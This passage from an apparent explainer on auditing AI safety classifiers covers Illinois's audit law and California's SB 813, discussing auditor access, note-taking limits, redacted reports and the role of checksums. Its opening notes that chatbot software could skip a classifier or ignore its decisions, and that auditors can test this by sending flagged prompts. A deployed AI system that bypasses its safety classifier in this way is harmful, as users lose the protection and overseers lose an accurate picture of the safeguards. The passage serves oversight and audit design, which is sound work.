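The chatbot software around an attested classifier could skip the classifier for some users or ignore its decisions, so the attestation should cover that software too. If it doesn't, the auditor can send the chatbot some prompts that the classifier flags and check whether the chatbot blocks them.

### What audit laws require

A contract usually determines whether an auditor gets any of these forms of access, but some laws now address the question. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers of the most powerful AI models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. As of July 2026, it was the only US AI law that required outside audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

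The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. But the developer can require the auditor to review them on its premises, and can restrict copying and even note-taking, for reasons that include protecting trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. Both of the usual reasons for withholding a classifier would probably qualify, so many auditors may end up with supervised on-site access.

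The Act's audit requirements don't mention builds, checksums or repeated runs. An auditor could argue that file checksums are reasonably necessary, and the audit report has to describe the methodology and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. But a ban on note-taking could prevent the auditor from writing down a checksum, so the contract should explicitly allow the auditor to record checksums.

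The Act would also cover most safety classifiers only indirectly. It applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Training a model with eight billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ calculations, less than a hundredth of the threshold, by the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token. The audit checks whether a developer meets the Act's requirements, including following its own published safety framework. A classifier would therefore matter mainly if the framework relies on it as a safeguard for a larger model.

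Outsiders will see less than the auditor does. The developer must publish the audit report but can redact it, for example to protect trade secrets. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to that report. If the developer redacts the checksums, outsiders can't use them to check a later deployment.

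California took a different approach with SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to act on the selection and regulation of "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. BSA, a software trade group that had concerns about the bill, wrote in August that the amended version doesn't require developers to hire such an organization or undergo an audit.

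The California law seems to deal more with who is qualified to verify an AI system than with what a developer has to show the verifier. That could change as the agency convenes working groups to help identify standards. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one kind of audit in an earlier version of the bill was an assessment under an "advanced safety standard". If the final system works similarly, the people who write those standards could require developers to provide checksums, build records or attestations.
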